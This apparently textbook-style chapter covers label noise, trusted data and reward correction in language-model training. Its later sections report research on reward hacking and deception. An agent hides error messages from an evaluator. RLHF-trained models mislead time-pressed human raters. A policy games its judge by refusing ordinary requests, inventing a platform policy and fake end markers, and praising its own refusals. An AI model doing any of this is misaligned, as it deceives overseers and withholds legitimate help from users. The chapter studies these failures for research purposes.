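A trusted set can also supply the error rates that corrected losses need. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2018) proposed a method called gold loss correction in *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks on Labels Corrupted by Severe Noise*. It has three steps:

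1. Train a classifier on the untrusted labels. It learns to predict the label that the untrusted source would give, mistakes included.
2. Run this classifier on the trusted examples. Its average prediction for each true class gives one part of the source's confusion matrix.
3. Train a new classifier on everything. Trusted examples use the ordinary loss. For untrusted examples, the confusion matrix converts the classifier's prediction of the true label into a prediction of the untrusted label, and the loss compares that with the recorded label.

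Suppose the first classifier predicts acceptance with an average probability of 80% on good responses and 10% on bad ones. If the new classifier gives a response a 90% chance of being good, the source should accept it with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73. A recorded rejection then gives a loss of 1.31, compared with 2.30 if the source were perfect.

For an accept-or-reject source, the trusted labels are needed only to estimate two error rates, so a small set can correct many untrusted labels. But like the other corrections for known error rates, this method can fail when errors depend on anything besides the true class.

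### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in *Science* in 2023, corrects a judge's estimate without assuming anything about why the judge errs. Suppose a judge prefers model A's response to model B's in 70% of 10,000 pairs. On another 200 pairs, which experts have also labelled, the judge prefers A in 71% and the experts in 63%. The judge therefore overstates A's win rate by about 8 points, and the corrected estimate is 70 − 8 = 62%.

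In general, let $f$ be the judge's label and $y$ the expert's, each 1 if it favours A and 0 if not. With $N$ pairs that only the judge has labelled and $n$ that both have, the estimate and its variance are

$$\hat\theta=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i+\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}(y_j-f_j),\qquad \text{Var}(\hat\theta)=\frac{\text{Var}(f)}{N}+\frac{\text{Var}(y-f)}{n}$$

The first part of the variance is tiny because $N$ is large. The second depends on how often the judge and the experts disagree. If they disagree on 16% of the 200 pairs, the standard error is 2.8 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 56.5% to 67.5%. The experts' labels alone would give 63% with a standard error of 3.4 points. The judge's 10,000 labels therefore reduce the error about as much as 95 extra expert labels would. If the disagreement rate were above roughly 23.5%, the corrected estimate would be noisier than the experts'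 labels alone.

A refinement called PPI++ avoids that problem by multiplying the judge's labels by a weight, which shrinks towards zero when the judge is uninformative. The best weight here is about 0.68, and it lowers the standard error to 2.6 points. With the best weight, and however many pairs the judge labels, the trusted labels become worth at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

times their number, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's labels and the experts'. In the example $\rho$ is 0.65, so 200 expert labels can never do the work of more than about 350. A correlation of 0.9 would raise the limit to about 1,050. Once a judge has labelled a large sample, a better judge helps and more labels from the same judge don't.

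Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, shows that the basic PPI formula for estimating an average is algebraically the same as an estimator that survey statisticians published in 1976. PPI++ corresponds to their generalised regression estimator. Mozer argues that users of the new methods should borrow survey theory on how to allocate a limited sample.

The trusted sample has to represent the rest of the data. Suppose the judge overstates A's share by 16 points on open-ended prompts and not at all on factual ones, and half of the pairs are of each kind. A random sample reveals the average bias of 8 points. If the experts label only factual prompts because these take less time, they find no bias, and the estimate stays near 70%. The developer can oversample one kind of prompt if they know the sampling rates and weight the labels accordingly, but every kind must have some chance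 of selection.

Even with a representative sample, the method corrects only the overall average. Subtracting 8 points from the average for each kind of prompt would give the wrong answer for both, and the judge's 10,000 individual labels would still contain as many mistakes as before.

### Debiasing preference training

A training loss is also an average, so the same correction applies to it. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, use it in a version of DPO called DB-DPO. It computes the DPO loss $L$ on pairs labelled by a judge, then subtracts an estimate of the judge's bias from pairs that people have labelled too:

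$$\frac1N\sum_{\text{judge only}} L(\text{judge's label})\;-\;\frac1n\sum_{\text{both}} w\,\big[L(\text{judge's label})-L(\text{human label})\big]$$

The human-labelled pairs may come from an older dataset, written by different models than the judge-labelled pairs. The weight $w$ compensates by counting a human-labelled pair more if the model that wrote the judge-labelled pairs would be likely to produce it.

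The bracket is zero when the judge and the human agree. When they disagree, it equals the margin by which the policy's implied scores favour the human's choice. The correction therefore pushes the policy towards that choice with constant strength, much like the extra push in robust DPO. Ordinary DPO, by contrast, pushes less as the policy comes to favour the labelled choice.

Their other method, DIPO, doesn't assume the Bradley–Terry model. It maximises the probability that a person would prefer the policy's response to one from the starting model. The judge estimates this probability on fresh responses at each step, and the human-labelled pairs correct the estimate, with weights that depend on how likely the current policy is to write each response. These weights could let the correction follow the policy as it changes, but Xia and colleagues limit them to between 0.8 and 1.25 to keep them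 from fluctuating too much. The correction therefore can't follow the policy far, because even a response that the policy has become ten times as likely to write gets a weight of at most 1.25.

The theory requires that both datasets use the same kinds of prompts, that the human-labelled responses cover everything the judge's pairs contain, and that the policy being trained can represent the best policy. Under these conditions, the part of the error that comes from the human labels depends on the disagreement rate divided by the number of human labels, $n$. If the judge disagrees with people half as often, half as many human labels give the same accuracy.

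Xia and colleagues tested the methods with deliberately biased judges. For film reviews, the judge favoured the first response; for summaries, the longer one; and for dialogue, the one it was more likely to generate itself. The judges agreed with the trusted labels only 63 to 67% of the time. By default, 20% of the pairs had trusted labels. The table shows win rates against the starting model for reviews and against existing responses for the other tasks.

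| Task and evaluator | DPO, mixed labels | DB-DPO | DPO, all labels trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, sentiment classifier | 83.1% | 86.8% | 89.9% |
| Summaries, Claude Haiku 5.5 | 71.8% | 74.6% | 81.6% |
| Summaries, GPT | 71.9% | 74.1% | 77.2% |
| Dialogue, Claude Haiku 5.5 | 57.0% | 59.7% | 64.5% |
| Dialogue, GPT | 53.8% | 55.4% | 58.9% |

DB-DPO closed 29% to 55% of the gap to training with only trusted labels. No people labelled these pairs. The trusted labels for summaries and dialogue came from Claude Haiku, so the GPT rows are the fairer test. Xia and colleagues trained each policy once, so the ranges they report reflect only the variation from the choice of test prompts.

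DIPO's win rate on film reviews was 3.3 points higher than that of the same method without the correction. Adding a term that uses only the trusted labels raised it by another 13 points, to 86.8%. But as Xia and colleagues point out, the extra term also halves the effective penalty for moving away from the starting model, so part of that second gain may come from the weaker penalty.

The main comparisons leave out a policy trained only on the trusted 20%. That run would be informative because the judges were so poor. If the two responses are equally likely to be better, 63% agreement corresponds to a correlation of about 0.26. For estimating an average, adding such a judge's labels would help no more than having 7% more trusted labels. Training a policy is a different problem, but much of DB-DPO's lead over training on the mixed labels may come from the extra influence it gives the trusted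 ones.

### Should the budget buy many cheap labels or a few good ones?

The experiments so far fixed the number of trusted labels in advance, but Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, studied how to divide a budget between trusted and untrusted labels. They built on Burns et al. (2023), who found that a large model trained on a weaker model's labels often becomes more accurate than those labels. Mallen and Belrose fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on yes-or-no versions of language tasks, first on weak labels from a 0.5-billion-parameter model and then on correct labels. They assumed that a correct label costs 1 unit and a weak label 0.1.

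| Budget, in units | Best accuracy | Share of labels that were weak |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 60% | All |
| 65 | 70% | All |
| 257 | 77% | 90% |
| 1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| 4,097 | 87% | None |

A small budget buys too few correct labels to teach the model much, so it is better spent on weak ones. With a large budget, weak labels only add mistakes. Mixing the two helps at budgets in between. At 257 units, weak labels made up 90% of the mix but only about half of the spending. Buying correct labels for the examples the partly trained model was least certain about raised accuracy from 77% to 79% at that budget, but made no difference at 1,025 units.

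Larger models needed fewer labels. On MMLU, 1,024 correctly labeled examples didn't reliably bring out Llama-3 8B's existing ability, while 256 brought out most of Llama-3 70B's. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% with only ten, the smallest number that OpenAI's service accepted, so Mallen and Belrose never found a budget at which weak labels would have helped it. These models are now old, and newer ones should need even fewer labels for tasks they can already do. But MMLU tests familiar knowledge, and a model can't be expected to learn an unfamiliar standard, such as what makes a good research proposal, from ten examples.

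### Trusted labels on easier tasks

Sometimes people can't label the task that matters but can label an easier one. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested whether labels on easy tasks can guide methods that use no labels on the hard task.

Most of these methods use a linear probe, which scores a statement by how far the model's internal activations lie along some direction. Contrast-consistent search can find such a direction without labels. It presents each statement twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and looks for a direction that gives the two versions confident, opposite scores. Truth would produce this pattern, but so would any other property that flips between the two versions, such as whether a character in the prompt agrees with the answer.

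Trusted labels on an easy task might rule out such alternatives. The combined method therefore minimises a weighted sum of the contrast-consistent loss on the hard task and a supervised loss on easy statements about which of two numbers is larger. A variant takes 128 or 256 candidate directions and gives more weight to those that do well on the easy statements.

Canavan and colleagues built datasets with three difficulties that earlier tests lacked:

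- **A feature more prominent than truth.** In one dataset, a character endorses one of two solutions to a school maths problem, chosen at random. Another contains political claims, which have both a factual rating and a political leaning.
- **Unbalanced examples.** Sequences of computer commands are 50%, 99% or 100% safe in training, and the method must then tell safe sequences from malicious ones.
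- **Questions without a right answer.** Maths solutions appear alongside political value judgements, on which a good method should be much less confident.

An endorsement lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 points. Extra punctuation, a less prominent feature, usually lowered it by less than 5. On the political claims, almost every method tracked political leaning better than factual accuracy, even though the question in the prompt was about accuracy. Only ensembles of directions found by principal component analysis avoided this problem, but they failed on a similar test with toxic comments. Only a method that repeatedly prompts the model with its own earlier answers avoided it there.

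When at least 99% of the computer-command training examples were safe, the probe trained only on number comparisons did best, because it never used those examples. With Llama 3.1 70B, it ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one 87% of the time, and no other method exceeded 75%. With the 8B model, it did so only 67% of the time. In the last test, every method was nearly as confident about politics as about maths, or more so. According to the summary in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), the self-prompting method classified all the politically liberal answers as correct.

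The easy labels probably helped so little because the easy task contains none of these difficulties. A statement that 7 is larger than 5 has no political leaning, so a direction that mixes truth with politics fits the easy labels as well as one that tracks truth alone. Every number comparison also has a definite answer, so the labels include no examples where the right output is uncertainty. An easy set that varied the distracting features independently of truth should work better, but designing one requires knowing what those features are.

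The best method also varied by dataset, and a developer without labels on the hard task couldn't tell which to use. Canavan and colleagues also gave the unsupervised probes some help by using the correct labels to choose which end of each probe's direction meant "true". A handful of trusted labels on the real task would usually be enough for that choice, but without any, a probe could have true and false reversed. The study tested probes and prompts on Llama models without fine-tuning, so other methods may do better.

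### Checking a policy that grades itself

Training a policy to match its own majority answer can work surprisingly well for a while. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, only 37% of the majority answers were correct at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were correct. For example, if three of 16 responses share a wrong answer and the other 13 each give a different wrong answer, the majority answer is wrong, but those 13 responses still correctly receive a reward of zero. This kind of training raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2024 from 12.9 to 40.2.

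Rewarding the three wrong responses makes their answer more common. Liao and colleagues describe the resulting loop, in which the wrong answer wins later votes by larger margins. Gupta and Joshi report that in one study, every reward of this kind eventually led to collapse on large training sets, and even the most stable one did so within about 1,000 steps. In one run, the share of correct rewards fell from 80% to 48% in about 260 steps while the training reward kept rising.

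*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) offers an explanation for the early success. All prompts update the same parameters, so in a typical batch, a prompt's own update accounts for less than 1% of the change in the policy's answers to it. Wrong labels therefore do harm only when their effects align across many prompts. In five models, the errors from majority votes were no more aligned across prompts than random rewards were, and the average update pointed in almost exactly the same direction as one from correct labels. Training with correct labels still gave better final results. Small differences may add up over many steps, and a shared habit, such as a preference for one answer format, could align the errors later.

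Correcting a consistently wrong consensus takes outside evidence. More careful voting can't do it, even with the method in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, which gives less influence to labels that might change if the responses were sampled again.

*JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gets this evidence from Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs. For each problem, the policy writes eight responses, and the system tries to prove the most common answer correct. If it succeeds, the responses with that answer earn a reward. This takes one check per problem instead of one per response. The check is imperfect because a language model first has to translate the problem into Lean. It accepted 88% of the correct answers, and 84.5% of the answers it accepted were correct.

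When the proof fails, a fallback reward called ResZero favours answers that are popular among the responses outside the majority. If five of the eight responses agree on an unproved answer, two agree on another and one gives a third, the advantages after GRPO's standardisation are about −0.03 for each majority response, +1.20 for each of the two and −2.26 for the last. Chen and colleagues describe the fallback as penalising the majority, but in this case it mainly promotes the second most common answer. The table shows the average over nine benchmarks.

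| Reward | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, no proofs | 32.6 | 30.9 | 41.4 |
| Proofs; nothing if the proof fails | 33.5 | 30.6 | 43.2 |
| Proofs; majority vote if the proof fails | 28.3 | 30.6 | 34.2 |
| Proofs; ResZero if the proof fails | 35.4 | 31.9 | 43.9 |
| *Correct answers for every problem* | 35.6 | 31.5 | 43.9 |

Policies trained with ResZero did about as well as those trained on correct answers. ResZero's lead over plain voting is at most 2.8 points, so confirming it would take repeated runs. By Chen and colleagues' formula, the first and third rows describe the same reward, because the majority answer earns it whether or not the proof succeeds. They take the third row's lower scores as evidence that rewarding an unproved majority speeds up collapse, but the difference, up to 7.3 points, must come from chance or an undocumented detail.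 Both Qwen policies in the third row scored zero on two AIME exams, so they had probably collapsed by the time of the test, while those in the first row hadn't.

### Which answers are worth checking?

When no program can check the answers, a developer has to buy correct ones. Egashira and colleagues spread their oracle's verdicts evenly over training. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) instead try to buy answers for the problems where they make the most difference, and use majority votes for the rest.

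This difference is the distance between two sets of advantages for a problem's responses, one computed with the correct answer and the other with the majority's. If the majority is right, the distance is zero. Suppose five of eight responses agree on a wrong answer. If the other three are correct, the correct label reverses the sign of every advantage, and the distance reaches its maximum of 5.7. If no response is correct, the distance is only 2.8, because the correct label removes a false reward but leaves nothing to reinforce. Labels are therefore most valuable for problems that a large minority of the responses solve.

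Computing the distance requires the correct answer, so the practical method, CARE (unrelated to the judge-combining method of the same name), predicts the distance instead. It trains two small classifiers on the correct answers obtained so far. One estimates whether the majority answer is right, and the other estimates how much a correction would change. Both use the vote split, the response lengths and the policy's internal activations.

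Wang and colleagues trained three Qwen3 base models and obtained correct answers for 20% of the problems. The table shows average scores on six maths benchmarks.

| Source of the labels | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote only | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| Plus correct answers for a random 20% | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| Plus correct answers where the votes were most divided | 22.5 | 31.5 | 36.9 |
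| Plus correct answers where the true distance was largest | 22.8 | 35.0 | 39.5 |
| CARE | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| *Correct answers for every problem* | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

Obtaining trusted answers for randomly chosen problems was no better than obtaining none. Most of the wrong majority answers remained in the training data, and some of the trusted answers went to problems where the majority was already right. Divided votes were also a poor guide to which problems needed trusted answers, perhaps because the most damaging wrong answers often win by a large majority.

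CARE did much better, but only partly because of its choice of problems. It even beat the method that chose problems using the true distances, which shouldn't be possible if choosing well were its only advantage. CARE also discards problems where the vote seems unreliable and it has no trusted answer, and it gives the remaining votes less weight when they seem less reliable. The other methods in the table train on every vote. When Wang and colleagues dropped all the votes and trained only on the trusted answers, every other way of choosing problems improved, including random choice. With 20% of the answers correct, most of the untrusted labels did more harm than good.

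Removing the votes from CARE lowered its scores for all three models. With the 4B model, CARE did best when it kept the votes on the quarter of the problems where they seemed most reliable. With the smallest model, buying 40% of the answers was enough to match training on all of them.

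## What happens when the trusted source is itself wrong?

Reliability weights, error rates and corrected losses depend on labels that someone treats as correct. When those labels are wrong, a developer misjudges every source measured against them. This is worse than added noise, because a source looks better the more of the labels' errors it repeats.

### Agreement with a flawed key

Suppose an answer key is wrong on 10% of yes-or-no items. Source A is 95% accurate, and its errors are independent of the key's. It agrees with the key when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 86% of items. Source B is 90% accurate but repeats every error in the key, so it agrees with the key on every item and ranks above A when sources are ranked by agreement.

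Log-odds weights based on these figures would be 1.82 for A, instead of the correct 2.94, and infinite for B. Even if the developer cautiously assumes that B is 99.9% accurate, its weight is 6.91 instead of 2.20. The weighted vote therefore always follows B, even though A is right in 68% of their disagreements. As a result, the vote is right 90% of the time, while A alone would be right 95% of the time.

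B doesn't need to copy the whole key to win. If a source is wrong on a share $e$ of the items, the key on a share $k$, and both on a share $b$, they agree on

$$1-e-k+2b$$

A source that is 90% accurate overtakes A once it repeats more than 30% of the key's errors. That much overlap is plausible if the source learned from the annotators who wrote the key, or if one language model produced both.

Errors in an answer key also matter more as policies improve. Suppose the key is wrong on 3% of problems with open-ended answers, and a policy's wrong answers never match the key. If the policy solves 80% of the problems, about 11% of its apparent failures are the key's mistakes, and that share rises to about 60% if it solves 98%.

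### How often is trusted material wrong?

Gupta and Joshi report that errors affect 11% of HumanEval's reference solutions and about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a dataset that marks individual steps in mathematical solutions as right or wrong. Tests for larger programming tasks are also weak. On 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software-repair tasks, an attacker who could keep revising found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong. A single attempt succeeded on 18.4%. These figures measure how many tasks have an exploitable gap, so the share of ordinary passing patches that are wrong could be much lower.

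Proof checkers come closest to an oracle, and researchers have audited the material around them unusually well. A checker such as Lean can verify that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means the same thing as the original problem. Small details of the language can change the meaning, such as the rule that 2 − 3 equals 0 in Lean's natural numbers.

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a problem whose formal version assumed that no number smaller than N was a period of a certain sequence. Lean could trivially prove the opposite, so the assumptions contradicted each other. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the theorem was easy to prove and worthless.

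Automated checks on 13 versions of five benchmarks produced 4,833 warnings, 398 of them backed by mechanical proof of a defect. Half of those 398 came from one benchmark that contained axioms, which a prover can cite without proving anything. Several versions are copies of one another, so these counts can't be turned into error rates.

Human audits have measured how often hand-written formal statements are wrong. *ReForm* (2025), which trains a model to translate mathematics into Lean, reports that experts found errors of meaning in 16.4% of the formal statements in miniF2F, a set of competition problems, and in 38.5% of those in ProofNet, a set of undergraduate exercises. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) found discrepancies between the formal and informal versions of more than half of the miniF2F problems, but they used a stricter standard that also counted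 simplifications, such as a formal statement that supplies the answer students were asked to find.

Such defects can raise or lower scores. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested two provers on 20 statements with proven defects, and neither solved any. After the statements were corrected, one prover solved three and the other solved two. Simplified statements, by contrast, raise scores. In the best pipeline that Ospanov and colleagues tested, one model translated the miniF2F test problems and another proved 77.5% of them. The score fell to 49.2% when they gave no credit for proofs of greatly simplified problems. On a corrected version of the benchmark, it fell from 74.2% to 69.7%.

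Careful review reduces these errors but doesn't eliminate them. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) spent ten months writing 50 formal statements by hand, and mathematicians with Lean experience reviewed each one in depth. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol then audited the files and found mistakes in 11 of them. For another seven, they found that the published theorem was false as printed because it left out an assumption, usually a trivial one. One inequality, for example, needs a quantity to be at least 2, because if the quantity is 1, its logarithm is zero and the inequality fails.

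### An audit that reversed a ranking

*ReForm* introduced ConsistencyCheck, a benchmark built from its experts' judgments that measures how well language models recognise faithful translations. In *Fyan*, Zhao, Zou and colleagues (2026) rechecked 300 of the benchmark's labels, half "consistent" and half "inconsistent". Under their criterion, a formal statement had to restate the text, differing only by conversions that a reader sees at a glance. They upheld all 150 "inconsistent" labels but rejected 56 of the 150 "consistent" ones.

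They used both sets of labels to compare two judges built on the same language model. The direct judge gives only a verdict. Fyan's judge matches the objects, assumptions and conclusions of the two statements, and fixed rules turn the matches into a verdict.

| Labels | Direct judge | Fyan's judge |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.3% | 80.7% |
| Rechecked | 75.0% | 81.3% |

The direct judge had accepted 48 of the 56 statements, so it shared most of the leniency in the original labels and scored well because of it, much as source B did.

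However, this isn't strong evidence that Fyan's judge is better. Of the 56 statements, 36 were mathematically equivalent to the text but needed an argument to show it, 12 relied on a reading or assumption that the text didn't state, and only eight weren't equivalent at all. Correcting those eight alone couldn't have reversed the ranking, because the direct judge had 23 more correct verdicts under the original labels and eight corrections could have narrowed that lead by at most 16. The reversal therefore depends on a strict criterion chosen by the developers of the judge it favours. They argue that other proofs will build on an accepted statement, so a missed error does far more harm than a false alarm. For a different use, the original labels might be the better standard.

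### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Experts can also give bad labels because they lack information. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies evaluators who judge an agent from an incomplete record. In its main example, an agent installs software and can hide its error messages. An evaluator who sees no error message can't tell whether the agent never tried to install the software or tried, failed and hid the error.

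As a hypothetical example of how this uncertainty affects training, suppose a successful installation is worth +1, a failed one −5, and leaving the system alone 0. The installation works 60% of the time, and success always produces a visible message. When the record contains no message, the evaluator assumes a 20% chance of a hidden failure, so it estimates the value of that outcome as 0.2 × −5 = −1.

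| What the agent does | True average value | Average value to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the system alone | 0 | −1 |
| Tries, and shows any error | −1.4 | −1.4 |
| Tries, and hides any error | −1.4 | +0.2 |

The best choice is to leave the system alone, but training on the evaluator's feedback favours making an attempt and hiding the errors. This happens even though the evaluator has been honest and reasonable throughout, and the 20% estimate may have been right for the untrained agent.

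Lang and colleagues make this precise. Let $J$ be a policy's true average value and $J_{\text{obs}}$ its average value to the evaluator. Let $E^+$ be the average amount by which the evaluator overestimates what happened, counting underestimates as zero, and $E^-$ the average underestimate, counted the same way. By definition,

$$J_{\text{obs}} = J + E^+ - E^-$$

If a policy is worse than the truly best one but looks at least as good to the evaluator, it has a lower $J$ without a lower $J_{\text{obs}}$. Compared with the best policy, it must therefore raise $E^+$, lower $E^-$, or both. Lang and colleagues call raising $E^+$ *deceptive inflation*. Hiding the errors is an example, since it raises $E^+$ from 0 to 1.6.

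They call the second *overjustification*, in which the agent accepts a lower true value to make a good impression. Suppose the agent can't hide errors but can, for a penalty of 0.5, produce a detailed log proving that it left the system alone. The log removes the evaluator's suspicion and makes the evaluation accurate, raising the apparent value from −1 to −0.5, but the penalty lowers the true value from 0 to −0.5.

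Adding more evaluators with the same record wouldn't help, because they would all lack the same information. If developers know what evaluators believe when they see each record, they can sometimes infer the true values from the feedback. In other cases the feedback fits several sets of values, and a policy trained on the wrong set can be arbitrarily bad. Lang and colleagues report small experiments in which modelling the evaluator's view improved the policy, but they describe these as a proof of concept.

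### Learning to persuade the evaluator

Evaluators who are short of time can miss errors even when they can see the whole response. Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with 150 hours of human evaluation. They compared people's verdicts on a model's answers with known correct answers, before and after the model was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback. The reward was not designed to encourage misleading answers. After training, the evaluators' false-positive rate was 24% higher on questions about long passages and 18% higher on programming problems.

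Researchers could measure that failure because the answers were known. For open-ended writing, they often use a strong language model as the standard instead, and keep it out of training so that the policy can't learn to exploit it. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* that the policy can learn to exploit that model anyway.

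Their standard was gpt-oss-120b, which scored responses from 0 to 9. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores, used those judges to train policies for up to 1,200 steps, and then scored the resulting policies with the standard. Some judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first, and most of the judges that reasoned had learned by imitating the standard's written reasoning. The table shows agreement on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance.

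| Judge used in training | Agreement with the standard | What the standard's scores of the policies showed |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Exploitation of the judge |
| 14B, no reasoning, with the standard's rubrics | 89.7 | Exploitation of the judge |
| 4B, reasoning learned without imitation | 85.1 | Exploitation of the judge |
| 4B, reasoning imitated from the standard | 85.9 | Continued improvement |
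| 8B, reasoning imitated from the standard | 89.3 | Continued improvement |

Liu, Yu and colleagues read the responses of a Llama-3.1-8B policy trained with the 4B judge and found that it had stopped answering requests, even though the last two rows make the training look successful. Asked for an essay on the habits of successful people, it refused, cited a platform policy it had made up, added a marker suggesting that the response had ended, and then praised the refusal as correct. All of the more than 100 responses they inspected used this strategy. The standard's instructions already included warnings against such tricks, and further changes to the instructions didn't help.

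The strategy also worked on a judge that was not part of the experiment. On Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark where GPT-4.1 compares pairs of responses, the policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini. Another Llama policy, trained with a judge that compared pairs, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, almost level with o3. It invented extra requirements that only its own response met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as if the user had set them. Qwen policies trained the same way scored lower on the benchmark. Both deceived judges come from OpenAI, so the second wasn't a very independent check.

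The two 4B judges agreed with the standard about equally often, but only the judge that had imitated the standard's reasoning produced policies that the standard rated too highly. Imitation probably passed on the standard's weaknesses, so policies that learned to exploit the judge also exploited the standard. The judges trained without imitation had different flaws, which the standard could still detect. A training judge that closely resembles the held-out standard may therefore make exploitation harder to notice.

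### Combining two rewards when either may be wrong

Sometimes a developer has two trusted sources that contradict each other. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, give the example of Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but almost always eats cake. One method infers her preferences from what she says and another from what she does, and each assigns high confidence to its result.

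Multiplying the evidence from independent sources, as Bayes' rule does, is correct when the model of each source is correct, and the log-odds rule depends on the same condition. When a model is wrong, multiplication can produce high confidence in a value that neither source supports. Suppose one source estimates a feature's value at 0 and the other at 10, each with normally distributed error and a standard deviation of 1. The product of the two distributions is centred on 5 with a standard deviation of 0.71. It is narrower than either source's distribution, even though a value of 5 is extremely unlikely under both.

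Krasheninnikov and colleagues argue that such a conflict should make the agent less certain. It should keep a broad range of possible rewards, avoid closing off options, and ask for more information. They want the range to have four properties:

- **Feature-by-feature mixtures.** If each source may have got some features wrong, the range should include every reward that takes each feature's value from one source or the other.
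- **Intermediate trade-offs.** If one source implies that Alice wants the shortest flight and the other the cheapest, the range should include rewards that favour the flights in between.
- **Informativeness.** Where both rewards lead to the same behaviour, the rewards in the range should lead to it too. Otherwise the agent would never dare to act.
- **Balance.** The behaviours that the two sources favour should be about equally common in the range, even if one source uses larger numbers.

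Their algorithm, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), mixes behaviours instead of numbers:

1. It draws a random proportion $b$ between 0 and 1.
2. It simulates a set of behaviours. Each one comes from an agent pursuing the first reward with probability $b$, and otherwise from an agent pursuing the second.
3. It uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour, to find a single reward that explains the whole set.
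4. It repeats this with new proportions to build up a range of rewards.

Every reward in the range leads to behaviour that is, on average, a blend of what the two original rewards produce. So an agent that follows any of them does at least as well on the true reward as it would by following the worse of the two originals. A variant called MIRD-IF widens the range by simulating agents for all the feature-by-feature mixtures.

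| Method | Informative when sources agree | Feature-by-feature mixtures | Intermediate trade-offs | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the two rewards | Only if they agree on all behaviour | No | No | No |
| Multiply normal distributions | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| MIRD | Yes, for each feature separately | No | No | Yes |
| MIRD-IF | Only if all the mixtures agree | Yes | Yes | Yes |

(The second method qualifies for its two yeses because a normal distribution never quite reaches zero, however unlikely it makes a value.)

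No method has every property, and a test in a simulated kitchen shows why. Flour can become pasta or dough, and dough can become cake or toast. One reward strongly favours cake, the other strongly favours toast, and both mildly favour pasta. If both strong preferences might be mistakes, pasta could be best, so the agent should save the flour, as MIRD-IF does. If at least one source is right about what to make, the agent should make dough, as MIRD does, because dough can become either cake or toast. Whoever chooses the method therefore has to decide first how far to trust the sources.

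When one reward favoured cake and the other toast, MIRD and MIRD-IF were the least likely of seven methods to favour whichever reward was numerically larger, although they occasionally did nothing. These tests used a tiny world with simple rewards. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that drawing even one reward from the range could require too much computation for realistic tasks.

Because of the informativeness property, MIRD also preserves any bad behaviour that both sources favour. For example, if an expert and a reward model both rewarded padding, every reward in the resulting range would favour padding.

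### Can comparing sources repair the standard?

The yes-or-no example can be used to test several remedies. Suppose the developer obtains a second key that is also wrong on 10% of the items, but its errors are independent of those in the other sources. Suppose also that experts can correctly settle any disputed item. The table shows how often each source would then agree with the standard.

| Standard | Source A (truly 95%) | Source B (truly 90%) |
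|---|---|---|
| Original key | 86% | 100% |
| Only the items on which the two keys agree | 94% | 100% |
| Second key alone | 86% | 82% |
| Original key, after experts settle its disagreements with A | 95.5% | 90.5% |
| Original key, after experts settle its disagreements with B | 86% | 100% |

Dropping the items on which the keys disagree leaves a standard that is wrong only 1.2% of the time, but B still ranks first because this also removes nearly every item on which B is wrong. Scoring both sources against the second key gives the right order. That key is no more accurate than the first, but its errors are independent of the sources' errors, which matters more here for ranking them.

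Having experts review the items on which another source disagrees with the key works well if that source is independent of the key. If the source is A, they would review 14% of the items and find 95% of the key's errors. If it is B, they would find none, because B never disagrees with the key.

The audit by Browning and colleagues is a real example of the first kind, because the language models found mistakes that the human reviewers had missed. The effort involved depends on the number of false alarms. In a test by Ammanamanchi and colleagues on problems with known defects, GPT-5.2 detected 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct.

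Liu, Khajavi and colleagues (2025), in *Targeting Misalignment*, build adjudication into training. They sample several responses to a prompt and measure how far the reward model and the starting policy disagree about each one. With $r$ for the reward, $\pi$ for the probability that the policy gives the response, and $\mu$ and $s$ for the averages and standard deviations across the sample, the conflict score is

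$$\left|\frac{r-\mu_r}{s_r}-\frac{\log\pi-\mu_\pi}{s_\pi}\right|$$

People review the responses with the highest scores, and their feedback improves the reward model before the next round of training. In one example, the reward model gave a high score to advice on hiding the disposal of toxic chemicals, even though the policy was relatively unlikely to write it. This disagreement brought the mistake to a reviewer's attention.

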